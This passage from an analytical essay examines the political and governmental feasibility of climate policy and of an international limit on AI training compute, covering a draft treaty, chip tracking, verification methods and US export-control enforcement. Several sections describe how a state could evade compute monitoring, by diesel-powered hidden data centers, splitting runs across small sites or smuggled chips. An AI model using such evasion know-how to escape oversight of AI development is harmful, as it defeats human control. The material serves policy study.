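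Jewell and Cherp contrast this approach with a focus on benefits and motivations, which they say "mistakes desirability for feasibility". They think the gap between climate targets and climate action exists because too few actors can bear the costs, so it will narrow only as costs fall or capacities grow. If weak motivation were the cause, campaigners could close the gap quickly by stressing the urgency of the problem. Jewell and Cherp also cite evidence that advertising side benefits, such as cleaner air, is unlikely to win over the public.

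Most countries that introduced nuclear power were politically stable and had economies of more than $50 billion. Pakistan had an economy of $13 billion and had recently gone through a violent change of regime, but it built a reactor because India's bomb program gave it a powerful motive. Jewell and Cherp consider such exceptions rare. Their contrast between capacity and will is still too sharp, because much of what they call political cost is other people's unwillingness. A minister who supports a coal ban, for example, loses votes only if some voters don't want one.

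Jewell and Cherp's 2023 review defines feasible as "do-able under realistic assumptions" and gives the example of Anna, who wants to cross a lake. Crossing is feasible because she has a boat and is learning to sail. It becomes probable once she can sail and needs something from the other shore. But a climate policy depends on the abilities and choices of many people, so the review considers who will read the assessment. It finds that studies written for policymakers leave policymakers' choices open and treat the reactions of businesses, households and junior officials as fixed. Jewell and Cherp recommend doing this deliberately, so that an assessment doesn't rule out choices its readers could make or assume they have control they lack.

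Analysts also look for precedents. In *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021) compared the declines required by 1.5-degree climate scenarios with past declines. For coal in Asia, they found few or no precedents in most scenarios, and for coal in the rich OECD countries, few or none in half of them. This is good evidence that such declines would be unusual, but it can't separate capacity from will, since a decline may lack a precedent because nobody managed it or because nobody tried.

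### Pledges to end coal power

In *Prospects for powering past coal* (2019), Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues tested the approach on countries' decisions about whether to join the Powering Past Coal Alliance. A group of governments launched the alliance in 2017, and its members promise to phase out coal plants that do not capture their carbon. By the time of the study it had 30 national and 22 subnational members, which together had 4.4 percent of the world's coal capacity. The researchers used 11 national characteristics to predict membership among the 69 countries that got at least 1 percent of their electricity from coal, 14 of which were members.

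The best simple model used only two of the 11 factors. A country was more likely to have joined if coal supplied less of its electricity and if it scored higher on Freedom House's functioning-of-government index, which reflects transparency, checks on corruption and elected leaders' freedom from undue influence. Countries with higher income per person were also more likely to join, and those with larger coal industries were less likely. Countries with dirtier air had more to gain from quitting coal but were no more likely to join. Jewell and colleagues conclude that an affordable "entrance fee" may matter more than the benefits of membership.

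Germany is their example of a country with the capacity to pay high costs. It got 46 percent of its electricity from coal, more than any member, and mined about half of that coal itself. A 2019 plan nevertheless proposed to end coal power by 2038. It recommended €40 billion in aid for the affected regions, plus compensation for companies, workers and electricity users. The researchers did not yet know how much of the aid would be new money.

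Joining the alliance is a promise, so the study is stronger evidence about whether governments adopt a policy than about whether they carry it out. Many of the promises also required little change. Most members planned to close their plants at about the age when such plants retire anyway, and the early closures would avoid 1.6 billion tons of carbon dioxide, about 1/150 of what the world's existing coal plants were on course to emit.

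The two predictors don't fully determine whether a country commits to phasing out coal. Japan had almost the same coal share and government score as the Netherlands, and its plants were older. Yet the Dutch pledged to close three plants that had opened only in 2015, while Japan gave up its plans for a phase-out after the Fukushima nuclear accident led it to lower its targets for nuclear power. Events and decisions evidently matter as well as capacity, but the sample of 14 members is too small to show how much.

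### Climate scenarios with institutional limits

Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints*, built government capacity into the models. They ran 20 scenarios across eight models. The scenarios with institutional limits capped each region's carbon price, and most also capped how fast its emissions could fall. Both caps depended on the World Bank's score for government effectiveness, which covers how well a government makes, implements and enforces policy. The researchers projected the score to rise with income, education and gender equality, and used past cuts in sulfur dioxide pollution to help set the caps on the speed of emissions cuts.

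Without such limits, the most ambitious scenarios had about a 50 percent chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6 °C. With them, the chance fell to between 5 and 45 percent, depending on the model and the assumptions. If government effectiveness never improved beyond its 2020 level, and technology and energy demand also followed pessimistic assumptions, the chance of keeping warming below even 2 °C was only 30 to 50 percent.

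Limits on technology mattered less than institutional limits. For a path likely to stay below 2 °C, technological limits changed the 2050 carbon price by less than a factor of two in most models. Institutional limits raised it two- to threefold in the most capable regions, which had to make up for slower cuts elsewhere. Both kinds of limit together raised it three- to fourfold. Bertram and colleagues conclude that technology is no longer the most critical concern. The exact figures are less reliable than this conclusion because they depend on the researchers' simplified link between a governance score and a maximum carbon price.

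These scenarios assume that every government does as much as its institutions allow. The paper's estimate of a 5 to 45 percent chance of success applies "even under the highest possible ambition". Because the estimate assumes that governments try, the real chance would be lower if a capable government did not care about the climate.

A newer paper, *Political feasibility constraints global mitigation pathways*, models political support directly. It simulates 57 world regions from 2015 to 2100, each with a government and 1,000 households. Households vote according to their concern about the climate, their patience and their solidarity with other countries, while governments weigh those votes against international negotiations. The simulated world meets the Paris targets only with extreme combinations of attitudes. Early opposition can lock a region into weak policies even as climate damage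 becomes more obvious, so waiting for bad weather to change people's minds is not enough. These results depend on the modelers' assumptions about how people form attitudes, but they concern political support, which the institutional limits leave out.

### Is standing up to an industry capacity or will?

Suppose a government wants to close its coal plants and gives up because the coal industry objects. Jewell and Cherp define political capacity as the ability to see a policy through "given the presence of diverse interests", so for them this government lacks capacity. Skodvin would ask whether the industry's allies hold the votes that decide the matter, which most people would call a question of political will. The tools in this section classify the same event differently:

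| Tool or study | What the industry's success would show |
|---|---|
| Majone | A political constraint, since the policymaker doesn't control the industry |
| Moore and Khagram | Too little legitimacy and support |
| Mann | Limited despotic power, even if infrastructural power is great |
| Jewell and colleagues | Low capacity, which a poor functioning-of-government score would indicate |
| Bertram and colleagues | Low institutional capacity, if it lowers the government effectiveness score |

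Analysts can separate the two by looking at how an industry resists a law. If it persuades legislators to reject or repeal the law, the problem is one of political achievability. If the law stays in force but companies hide their records or hire away the inspectors, the problem is one of governmental feasibility, because the government is trying to enforce the law and failing. By this test, Germany's €40 billion belongs mostly under achievability, because it was meant to make the coal exit acceptable, although only a rich state could have offered it.

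An industry's size is a poor guide to its influence. Skodvin reports that Norway's energy-intensive mainland industries won an exemption from the carbon tax, while the offshore oil sector, which contributed far more to the economy, paid more and more during the 1990s.

Whether analysts classify an obstacle as a lack of capacity or a lack of will also affects their estimates. Someone estimating the prospects of a limit on AI training might use a country's governance score to lower both the chance that the country adopts the limit and the chance that the limit works. If the score is low because technology companies have power over elected leaders, they may count the companies' influence twice.

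## Could governments enforce a limit on AI training if they chose to?

If the United States and China both wanted to limit AI training and were willing to accept the downsides, they could probably find and control the large data centers that frontier training needs today. They would have much less control over small groups of chips, secret military projects and research. No government has tried to enforce such a limit, so the evidence comes from the chip supply chain, engineering studies and older arms treaties.

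The most detailed plan is the draft treaty in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Governments would cap training compute, bring AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips, restrict some research and inspect one another. Scher and colleagues believed these measures would be enough to hold off superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) if governments adopted them immediately, but warned that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective.

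### Setting the limit

The draft treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ operations would apply to further training of existing models.

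Many developers had already passed the upper threshold when Scher and colleagues proposed it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were above 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold both because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it and to allow for improvements in training methods. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

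A limit on training compute is easier to write into law than to enforce. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the European Union already places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That rule depends on reliable measurements of training compute, but the EU relies on figures reported by developers and, like the United States and Britain, has no independent technical means of checking them. A government enforcing a limit would have to know where AI chips are and what they are doing.

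### Bringing the chips together

Under the treaty, each country would have 120 days to place every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s under monitoring at a declared site. The H100 is a widely used NVIDIA chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centers could stay where they are. Owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips to a larger site, but they could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers do.

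The figure of 16 fits the two training thresholds. On optimistic but realistic assumptions, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would need:

10²² ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week, to reach the lower threshold

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) = 62.5 million seconds, or about two years, to reach the upper one

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore train a small model quickly but would need great patience to train a forbidden one.

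How easily a government can find chips depends on how many are in one place. A data center with more than 100,000 H100s uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can detect its power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect groups of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. For these, officials would have to rely on sales records, mandatory reports, interviews with technicians and payments to owners who come forward.

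Because AI chips are so concentrated, a government could bring most of them under monitoring quickly. The proposed schedule covers sites with more than 10,000 chips on the first day, more than 1,000 by the tenth, and more than 100 by the hundredth. It allows two years to find the smallest groups, but the treaty's own deadline is 120 days, so a country could break the treaty despite making every effort to comply.

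The danger also depends on how many chips remain hidden, rather than their share of the total. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later proposal for a US–Chinese agreement, estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of chips, but the missing 1.5 percent might still be enough for a forbidden training run if one organization controlled them.

### Tracking new chips

Governments have more control over future chips than over existing ones. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them. Most come from a version of a single TSMC manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants can run. Two or three companies dominate the supply of specialized memory for AI chips. The most advanced chips also depend on ASML's lithography machines, each the size of a school bus and weighing about 200 tons.

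*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy this supply chain. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at the same institute as Scher. The essay describes its proposals as first drafts that nobody should treat as authoritative.

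Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared data center. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The same factories often make phone chips, but inspectors could tell the two apart because AI chips have far more high-speed memory and specialized circuits for the arithmetic of training.

This concentration may not last, because China is building its own supply chain and already produces some notable AI chips. Taiwan, where TSMC has its main plants, poses a diplomatic problem because it cannot easily join a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

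Governments could also halt production of advanced AI chips. Barnett and colleagues describe a worldwide moratorium, which rival states could check for themselves because satellite images and electricity use would show whether a plant was running. Inspectors would not have to work out what any chip was doing. But existing chips would remain in use, and in 2025 forecasters expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow tenfold in two years. Each year of delay in starting a moratorium would therefore make it less effective, however well governments enforced it.

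### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one. They could install cameras, measure electricity use and data traffic, and require operators to keep a record of each job. They could then rerun a sample of the recorded jobs on other computers to see whether the results match.

One of the simpler methods is to slow the connections between groups of chips. With current techniques, chips exchange far more data when they train a large model together than when they answer users' questions. Slow connections can therefore prevent large training runs while leaving chatbots usable. Scher and Thiergart give this method their highest feasibility rating, but they warn that it may stop working if researchers find ways to train with less communication between chips.

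Under the treaty, operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check. Governments could therefore enforce a limit on the chips they know about even with poor monitoring tools, but people would lose more of the services those chips provide. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that better verification would allow more uses of AI to continue during a halt. Immature chip monitoring is thus mainly a reason to expect a more disruptive limit, at least for chips that governments have found.

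It is harder to check that existing models are not doing dangerous work, such as research on better AI. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this problem could wait, because models at the time did not obviously seem able to contribute much. Models now do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, so inspectors might have to monitor the models' work from the start.

### Restricting research

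The treaty would also restrict research, because better training methods weaken any compute limit. The restrictions would cover new ways of training general-purpose models, designs for faster AI chips, and methods of training outside monitored sites. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in related fields, and the United States and China would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organizations.

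Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could monitor a group of that size. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and some of them might make an important discovery.

Governments have restricted research before. A 1946 US law treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person works for a private company. In 1994 several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Similar measures would probably slow AI research, since most scientists want legal jobs and recognition from their colleagues. But a few people exploring a new idea on ordinary computers would be much harder to detect, so the restriction on research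 is the least enforceable part of the treaty.

### Inspecting each other

The United States and China would also use their own intelligence agencies to check each other's compliance. Each would promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and to offer asylum to whistleblowers. If there were credible evidence of a violation, inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country.

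States have run inspections on this scale before. American and Soviet or Russian inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first years of START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with the help of over 1,400 cameras. Scher and colleagues caution that such precedents show that states can set up this kind of system, but not that it would work for AI.

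Under the draft treaty, either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, a weakness that better technology would not fix. Inspecting a suspected site requires the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be those two countries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that other states can presume a violation when a country does not cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. But they would still have to decide how to respond without knowing what was inside the site.

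### Could a military base hide a data center?

A state that wanted to cheat would probably use a site that foreigners cannot enter. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, a military bunker in Colorado with its own diesel generators. The essay estimates that the generators could power about 10,000 of the most advanced AI chips, but that a long training run would need about one tank truck of fuel a day. A site with 200,000 chips would need 20 trucks a day.

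We can check these figures with a few assumptions. An H100 uses 0.7 kilowatts. A diesel generator produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity from a liter of fuel, and a typical tank truck holds about 35,000 liters. The number of trucks is then:

trucks per day = (chips × kilowatts per chip × 24) ÷ (4 × 35,000)

This gives 1.2 trucks a day for 10,000 chips and 24 for 200,000, so the essay's figures are about right for the chips alone. The servers that hold the chips also use electricity. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need 2.2 trucks a day and 200,000 would need about 45. Cooling would add to this, as would newer chips, which use more power.

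Deliveries of 45 fuel trucks a day to a remote mountain would be hard to explain, but one or two a day might not stand out at a large base that already gets regular deliveries. The example is therefore good evidence that a state could not secretly run hundreds of thousands of chips on diesel, but weak evidence that it could not run 10,000.

The calculation also leaves out other sources of power, though the essay says of nuclear plants that many states have experience in watching for new ones. The calculation doesn't show how quickly anyone would notice a violation, either. Daily deliveries over several months would suggest a frontier-scale training run, but the treaty's limit is much lower, and a hidden site could exceed it sooner.

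Scher and Thiergart are more skeptical than the essay about finding secret data centers. They expect that a state could spread a large training run across several smaller sites, each using too little electricity to attract attention. They recommend tracking the chips themselves, since a hidden data center is useless without them. If inspectors have followed every chip from the factory, they will know when some go missing. This would work well for future chips, but less well for those sold before tracking began, especially if smugglers handled them.

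A secret project would also need engineers, builders and suppliers, who would all know something about it. Any of them might report it if they thought superintelligence could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues expect governments to sign a treaty limiting AI training only when that fear is widespread. However, a state could choose staff for their loyalty and tell each of them very little.

Armies and intelligence agencies would also have legitimate secrets to protect. The draft lets them use more automated monitoring and admit fewer foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. This might make the treaty acceptable to them, but it would weaken human inspection where a rival would most suspect cheating.

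### How ready are the verification methods?

Researchers have rated many of these methods, but their ratings measure different things. Scher and Thiergart's scale assumes strong political will, yet its "Low" rating covers both political and technical difficulty, and they apply the scale inconsistently. They give "Medium" to having inspectors read a developer's code, although they call it "not particularly difficult, technically" and the only problems they mention are risks to privacy and security. They give "High" to inspecting military factories, although they name political will as a likely barrier. Political difficulty seems to have lowered the first rating but not the second.

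The "Low" label also covers methods that would be easy to build but would not work. One is to identify large training runs by the number of chips in use. Engineers could set this up in under a year, but a state could evade it by dividing one large job into many small ones.

Barnett and colleagues later rated 35 measures on technological readiness alone. They rated 15 "High" (no technological hurdles), 12 "Medium" (significant work needed) and 8 "Low" (not even a working prototype). The "High" measures include tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers and protecting whistleblowers. The "Low" measures include secure monitoring hardware for chips.

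| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Barnett and colleagues | Another assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of chips and their owners | High, under a year | High, for tracking shipments | Ansari: cloud companies' existing records are usable now |
| Whistleblower programs | High, under a year | High | Baker and colleagues: ready to use, but effectiveness unclear |
| Secure monitoring hardware on or beside chips | Medium, 2–5 years | Low | Ansari: needs research and development |

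Scher and Thiergart rated monitoring hardware by what engineers could build in a few years if governments pushed hard, while Barnett and colleagues rated it by what exists now, so they may not disagree about the facts even though their ratings differ. A government that wants a limit next month should use Barnett and colleagues' ratings, and one planning for 2030 can also use Scher and Thiergart's.

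Baker and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organization RAND, combine the methods into six layers. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices outside the chips that intercept data passing between them or measure things like electricity use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues argue that each layer could verify compliance by itself if states fully developed it, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

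The value of several layers depends on how independent they are. Suppose each of the three layers that rely on people has a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation (an invented number). If the layers are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. But a small and loyal staff could defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower program, so the combined chance would be lower.

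Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but they expect states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified, though many of these solutions have not been built or tested.

The study's conclusions also concern a higher limit than the treaty's. It considers the use of thousands of chips for several months, and 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the proposed limit. The study therefore gives reason for optimism about catching frontier-scale training, but much less about catching a run just above 10²⁴.

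Ansari surveyed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most important for treaties are the least developed. Officials can already use electricity records to spot large groups of chips. Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy when data centers cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to deceive it. On-chip meters that count operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. A treaty that depended on them would have to wait five and a half to eight years.

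Ansari criticizes existing policies for taking such tools for granted. American export controls assume that officials can check who uses a chip after its sale and notice when it passes through a third country, but provide no way to do either. Many treaty proposals similarly assume that chips will be able to prove what they have computed.

The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids part of this problem because human inspectors would visit the data centers until better hardware is ready. Ansari also thinks it could be enough for tampering with monitoring hardware to leave traces, as it does with the IAEA's seals on nuclear equipment, even if the hardware cannot resist every attack. A state might be able to break the device but would risk exposure at the next inspection. Relying on traces lowers the technical standard considerably, but it only deters a state that expects others to act on the evidence.

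Together, these studies suggest that two determined governments could begin enforcing a limit on known data centers within months, relying mainly on inspectors and switching off anything they could not check. Barnett and colleagues warn that without significant work now, a halt will be difficult in the future "even if there is will to do so".

### The cost to civil liberties

A government might be able to enforce a limit but do serious harm in the process. Critics made this objection to the chip rules in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which some called a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds by comparing the rules to those for prescription drugs such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, but most people hardly notice. Chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them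 and larger companies own them. Nobody would need a license for a phone or laptop.

Enforcing a limit would have real drawbacks, according to the essay. Its guess is that the chip industry, now regulated about as much as the average industry, would become one of the most heavily regulated in the United States. Training new models that anyone can download would eventually become illegal, and governments might have to tax consumer computers if production grew enough for people to train dangerous models on them.

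The comparison with pharmacies is convincing for factories and large data centers, but less so for the institute's treaty, under which officials would also interview researchers, monitor where they work and forbid some of them from publishing. Searching for hidden chips might also be more like policing illegal drugs. By the essay's own account, the ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches.

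Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the system. They argue that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence could gain more power than any government has today. This argument for accepting some risk of abuse only persuades people who think superintelligence is likely. Scher and colleagues also propose safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and control by more than one country. Baker and colleagues would confine verification to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any step that shuts chips down.

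These safeguards work best while dangerous training needs expensive equipment. Very few private individuals own 16 H100s, so the proposed limit would affect almost no one. If ordinary computers became powerful enough to train dangerous models, governments would have to monitor people's homes. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether that would be possible and believe it would be wrong in any case.

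## Do governments have the staff, money and legal powers to do it?

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of this kind of capacity. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, with support from both parties. Because the policy has already been adopted, its record since then is mainly evidence of how well the government can carry it out.

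### Who would do the work?

Several existing agencies might help enforce a limit on AI training, but their powers differ. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute test models in cooperation with the companies that make them. Both began without the power to stop a training run. The European Commission's AI Office has more legal power because it can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. None of the three was designed to search for hidden chips.

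The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the US Commerce Department, has the most relevant experience of any agency. Kurland (2024), then a senior enforcement official there, told Congress that a 2018 law had given the bureau "robust" regulatory, administrative and criminal powers. It can require export licenses, investigate violations, and put foreign companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them. But because these powers cover exports, they would not let BIS stop an American company from training a model in the United States on chips it had bought legally. A halt would probably need a new law.

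The bureau's own enforcement chief, David Peters, thinks its fines are too low. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* gives the maximum as about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the sale. Twice the value sounds severe, but its effect depends on how often smugglers are caught. Suppose a smuggler makes a profit of *m* on each dollar of sales and has a probability *p* of paying the maximum fine. Leaving aside prison and seized goods, smuggling stops paying only if:

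2*p* > *m*

If the profit margin were 50 percent, a figure invented for illustration, BIS would have to catch more than a quarter of the trade. More investigators would help it catch a larger share, and a higher maximum fine would reduce the share it needs to catch.

### How many people does the bureau have?

*Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the bureau's budget roughly doubled from 2013 to 2024, to about $190 million, a rise of 52 percent after inflation. Funded positions grew from 403 to 585, but more than half of the new ones went to an office that protects American communications networks, a separate job from controlling exports. Enforcement had 247 positions in 2024, and about 9 percent of positions across the bureau were vacant.

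These employees enforce export controls on many goods besides chips. The convictions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 include cases involving guns bound for Mexico, aircraft parts for Venezuela and a machine tool for Russia. A former agent said in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025) that most field offices have about 10 to 12 agents.

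Abroad, the bureau relies on export control officers at embassies and consulates. According to an amendment on the website of the House Rules Committee (2026), there were only 11 of them in 2025, and dozens of countries had no officer assigned. The annual report records 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries that year, and these officers made about 88 percent of them. If there were 11 officers throughout the year, each made nearly 150 checks on average, or about three a week. At that pace, an officer might have time to confirm that a machine tool has arrived, but would have little time to inspect a large data center.

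The administration has requested much more for fiscal 2027. Torres Trade Law puts the request at $450 million, including about $255 million for enforcement. According to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, the bureau also wants 57 more enforcement analysts, and 38 engineers who could testify as experts in criminal trials.

| | Earlier level | Recent level | Request for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | About $190 million (2024) | $235 million (2026) | $450 million |
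| Funded positions | 403 (2013) | 585 (2024) | 1,077 |
| Enforcement staff | 171 positions (2013) | 247 positions (2024) | 290 more agents |
| Officers abroad | 11 (2025) | 25 (2026) | More than 65 |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). In 2025, enforcement cost $87 million and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution, which supports his claim. But this income is unpredictable. A single $95 million penalty against the software company Cadence made up nearly 90 percent of the year's civil penalties.

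Money would not solve every problem. GAO found that the bureau had not done a long-term workforce plan since 2016, so it had not worked out how many people its growing workload required. Other departments that review export licenses could not easily get all the relevant information, which was scattered across several computer systems. A Senate investigation reported by Fortune (2024) found that the bureau's enforcement side had too few China specialists and Chinese speakers, while China had built "vast, barely disguised smuggling networks".

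### How many chips get through?

Nobody knows how many AI chips have reached China illegally. A letter from the Office of Senator Cotton quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, as saying that the smuggling his agency catches may be "just the tip of the iceberg". The letter also cites a US official's claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on NVIDIA's advanced Blackwell chips, probably at a data center in China.

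The largest known case gives some idea of the scale. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, that money would buy:

$2.5 billion ÷ ($500,000 ÷ 16) = 80,000 chips

At the speed assumed earlier, 80,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations, the upper limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, in about three and a half hours. The real number of chips was probably lower, because servers contain other expensive parts and newer chips cost more, but even a tenth as many would need only a day and a half. If the charges are true, one conspiracy involved enough chips to exceed the proposed limit many times over.

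NVIDIA denied for years that anyone was smuggling its best chips into China. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgment of the problem. Huang maintained that NVIDIA follows the export rules but can't control how its chips move through the supply chain.

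Many of the senators' questions were about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought NVIDIA chips. Huang testified that he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. NVIDIA later learned that Megaspeed did not want it to examine some of the chips at its data centers. NVIDIA stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the investigation was still open at the time of the hearing. It is not unusual for a complex investigation to take two years, but a forbidden model could be finished and in use within months.

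Some Chinese access to American chips involves no smuggling. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. More inspectors would not have prevented this where the rules allowed it.

China has no wish to enforce American export controls, and US officials can't freely inspect Chinese data centers. Under a joint limit on training, Chinese officials would be looking for hidden chips too, at least if their government was sincere. The draft treaty would also require tracking each chip from the factory, while today a chip may change hands several times after its legal sale. Smuggling therefore doesn't show that tracking new chips would fail, but it does mean that an unknown number of existing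 chips are already missing, and inspectors would have to find them.

### Too little capacity, or too little priority?

Weak enforcement may mean that officials can't do better or that their superiors have other priorities. One way to test this is to check whether the government also neglects measures that need almost no staff. If it does, a lack of inspectors can't be the whole explanation.

In a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, listed several such measures. BIS had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025, although it had made more than 460 additions in each of 2022 and 2023. According to press reports she cited, it had declined to add more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. In September 2025 it had also published a rule extending its restrictions to companies partly owned by those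 on the list, then suspended the rule for a year that November. Staff had already written the rule, so suspending it was a policy decision.

Other evidence supports this. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) observes that the government increasingly uses export controls as a foreign policy tool, which gives it a reason to relax them in return for something else. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, former officials allege that the Commerce Department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. On November 16, 2026, the department issued a rule covering remote access to computing power in foreign data centers. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Huang, who had just resigned over his personal conduct, including a relationship with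 a Megaspeed executive. NVIDIA later reinstated him. The law firm Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Because the rule appeared so soon after the scandal, a lack of attention probably delayed it, rather than a lack of staff.

The bureau disputes this picture. It reports that indictments rose from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025, and that civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million to $324 million. Some of Warren's evidence is also weaker than it appears, because nearly all of the slowdown she cites in export licensing happened before the current leadership took over. She compares an average wait of 38 days in 2023 with 62 days in 2025, but the bureau's annual report gives 60 days for 2024.

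Capacity and priority also affect each other over time. A shortage of inspectors today may have begun with someone else's decision not to fund or keep them. For fiscal 2026, the administration asked for a 77 percent increase in the bureau's budget. The House agreed but the Senate did not fully agree, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*. TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that staff turnover was nearly 20 percent and that the number of licenses processed fell by about a quarter.

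The frozen Entity List looks like a choice rather than a lack of capacity, unlike the shortage of officers abroad. Because governmental feasibility depends on what would happen if governments seriously tried, the smuggling record probably makes a training limit look harder to enforce than it is. A government that cared enough could double its enforcement staff, but not in a month, because investigators need training and engineers who understand AI chips can earn far more elsewhere. A limit introduced in an emergency would have to start with roughly the current staff.

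### Should private bodies do it instead?

Some people conclude that governments should not try to supervise frontier AI directly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorize private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary. Developers that showed they met a heightened standard of care would get protection from some lawsuits over harm that their customers caused by misusing their models. Several certifiers would compete, and the government would oversee them.

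Ball argues that a central regulator could not adapt quickly enough. Developers update their models almost weekly, and he estimates that the cost of a given capability falls to about a tenth within a year. Rules can also miss new methods. Many thresholds based on a model's training did not cover the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier but gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. He would therefore regulate companies rather than individual models, since companies change less often.

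Private bodies can pay higher salaries than a government agency and can change a testing method without waiting for a new regulation. Competition under the proposal would also let governments compare several approaches before choosing one.

Officials would still need much of the same expertise to judge whether the certifiers were any good. Fewer officials might be enough, but they would have to understand the tests well enough to notice when a certifier was going easy on its clients. Ball includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient, though how well those worked would depend on the officials who applied them.

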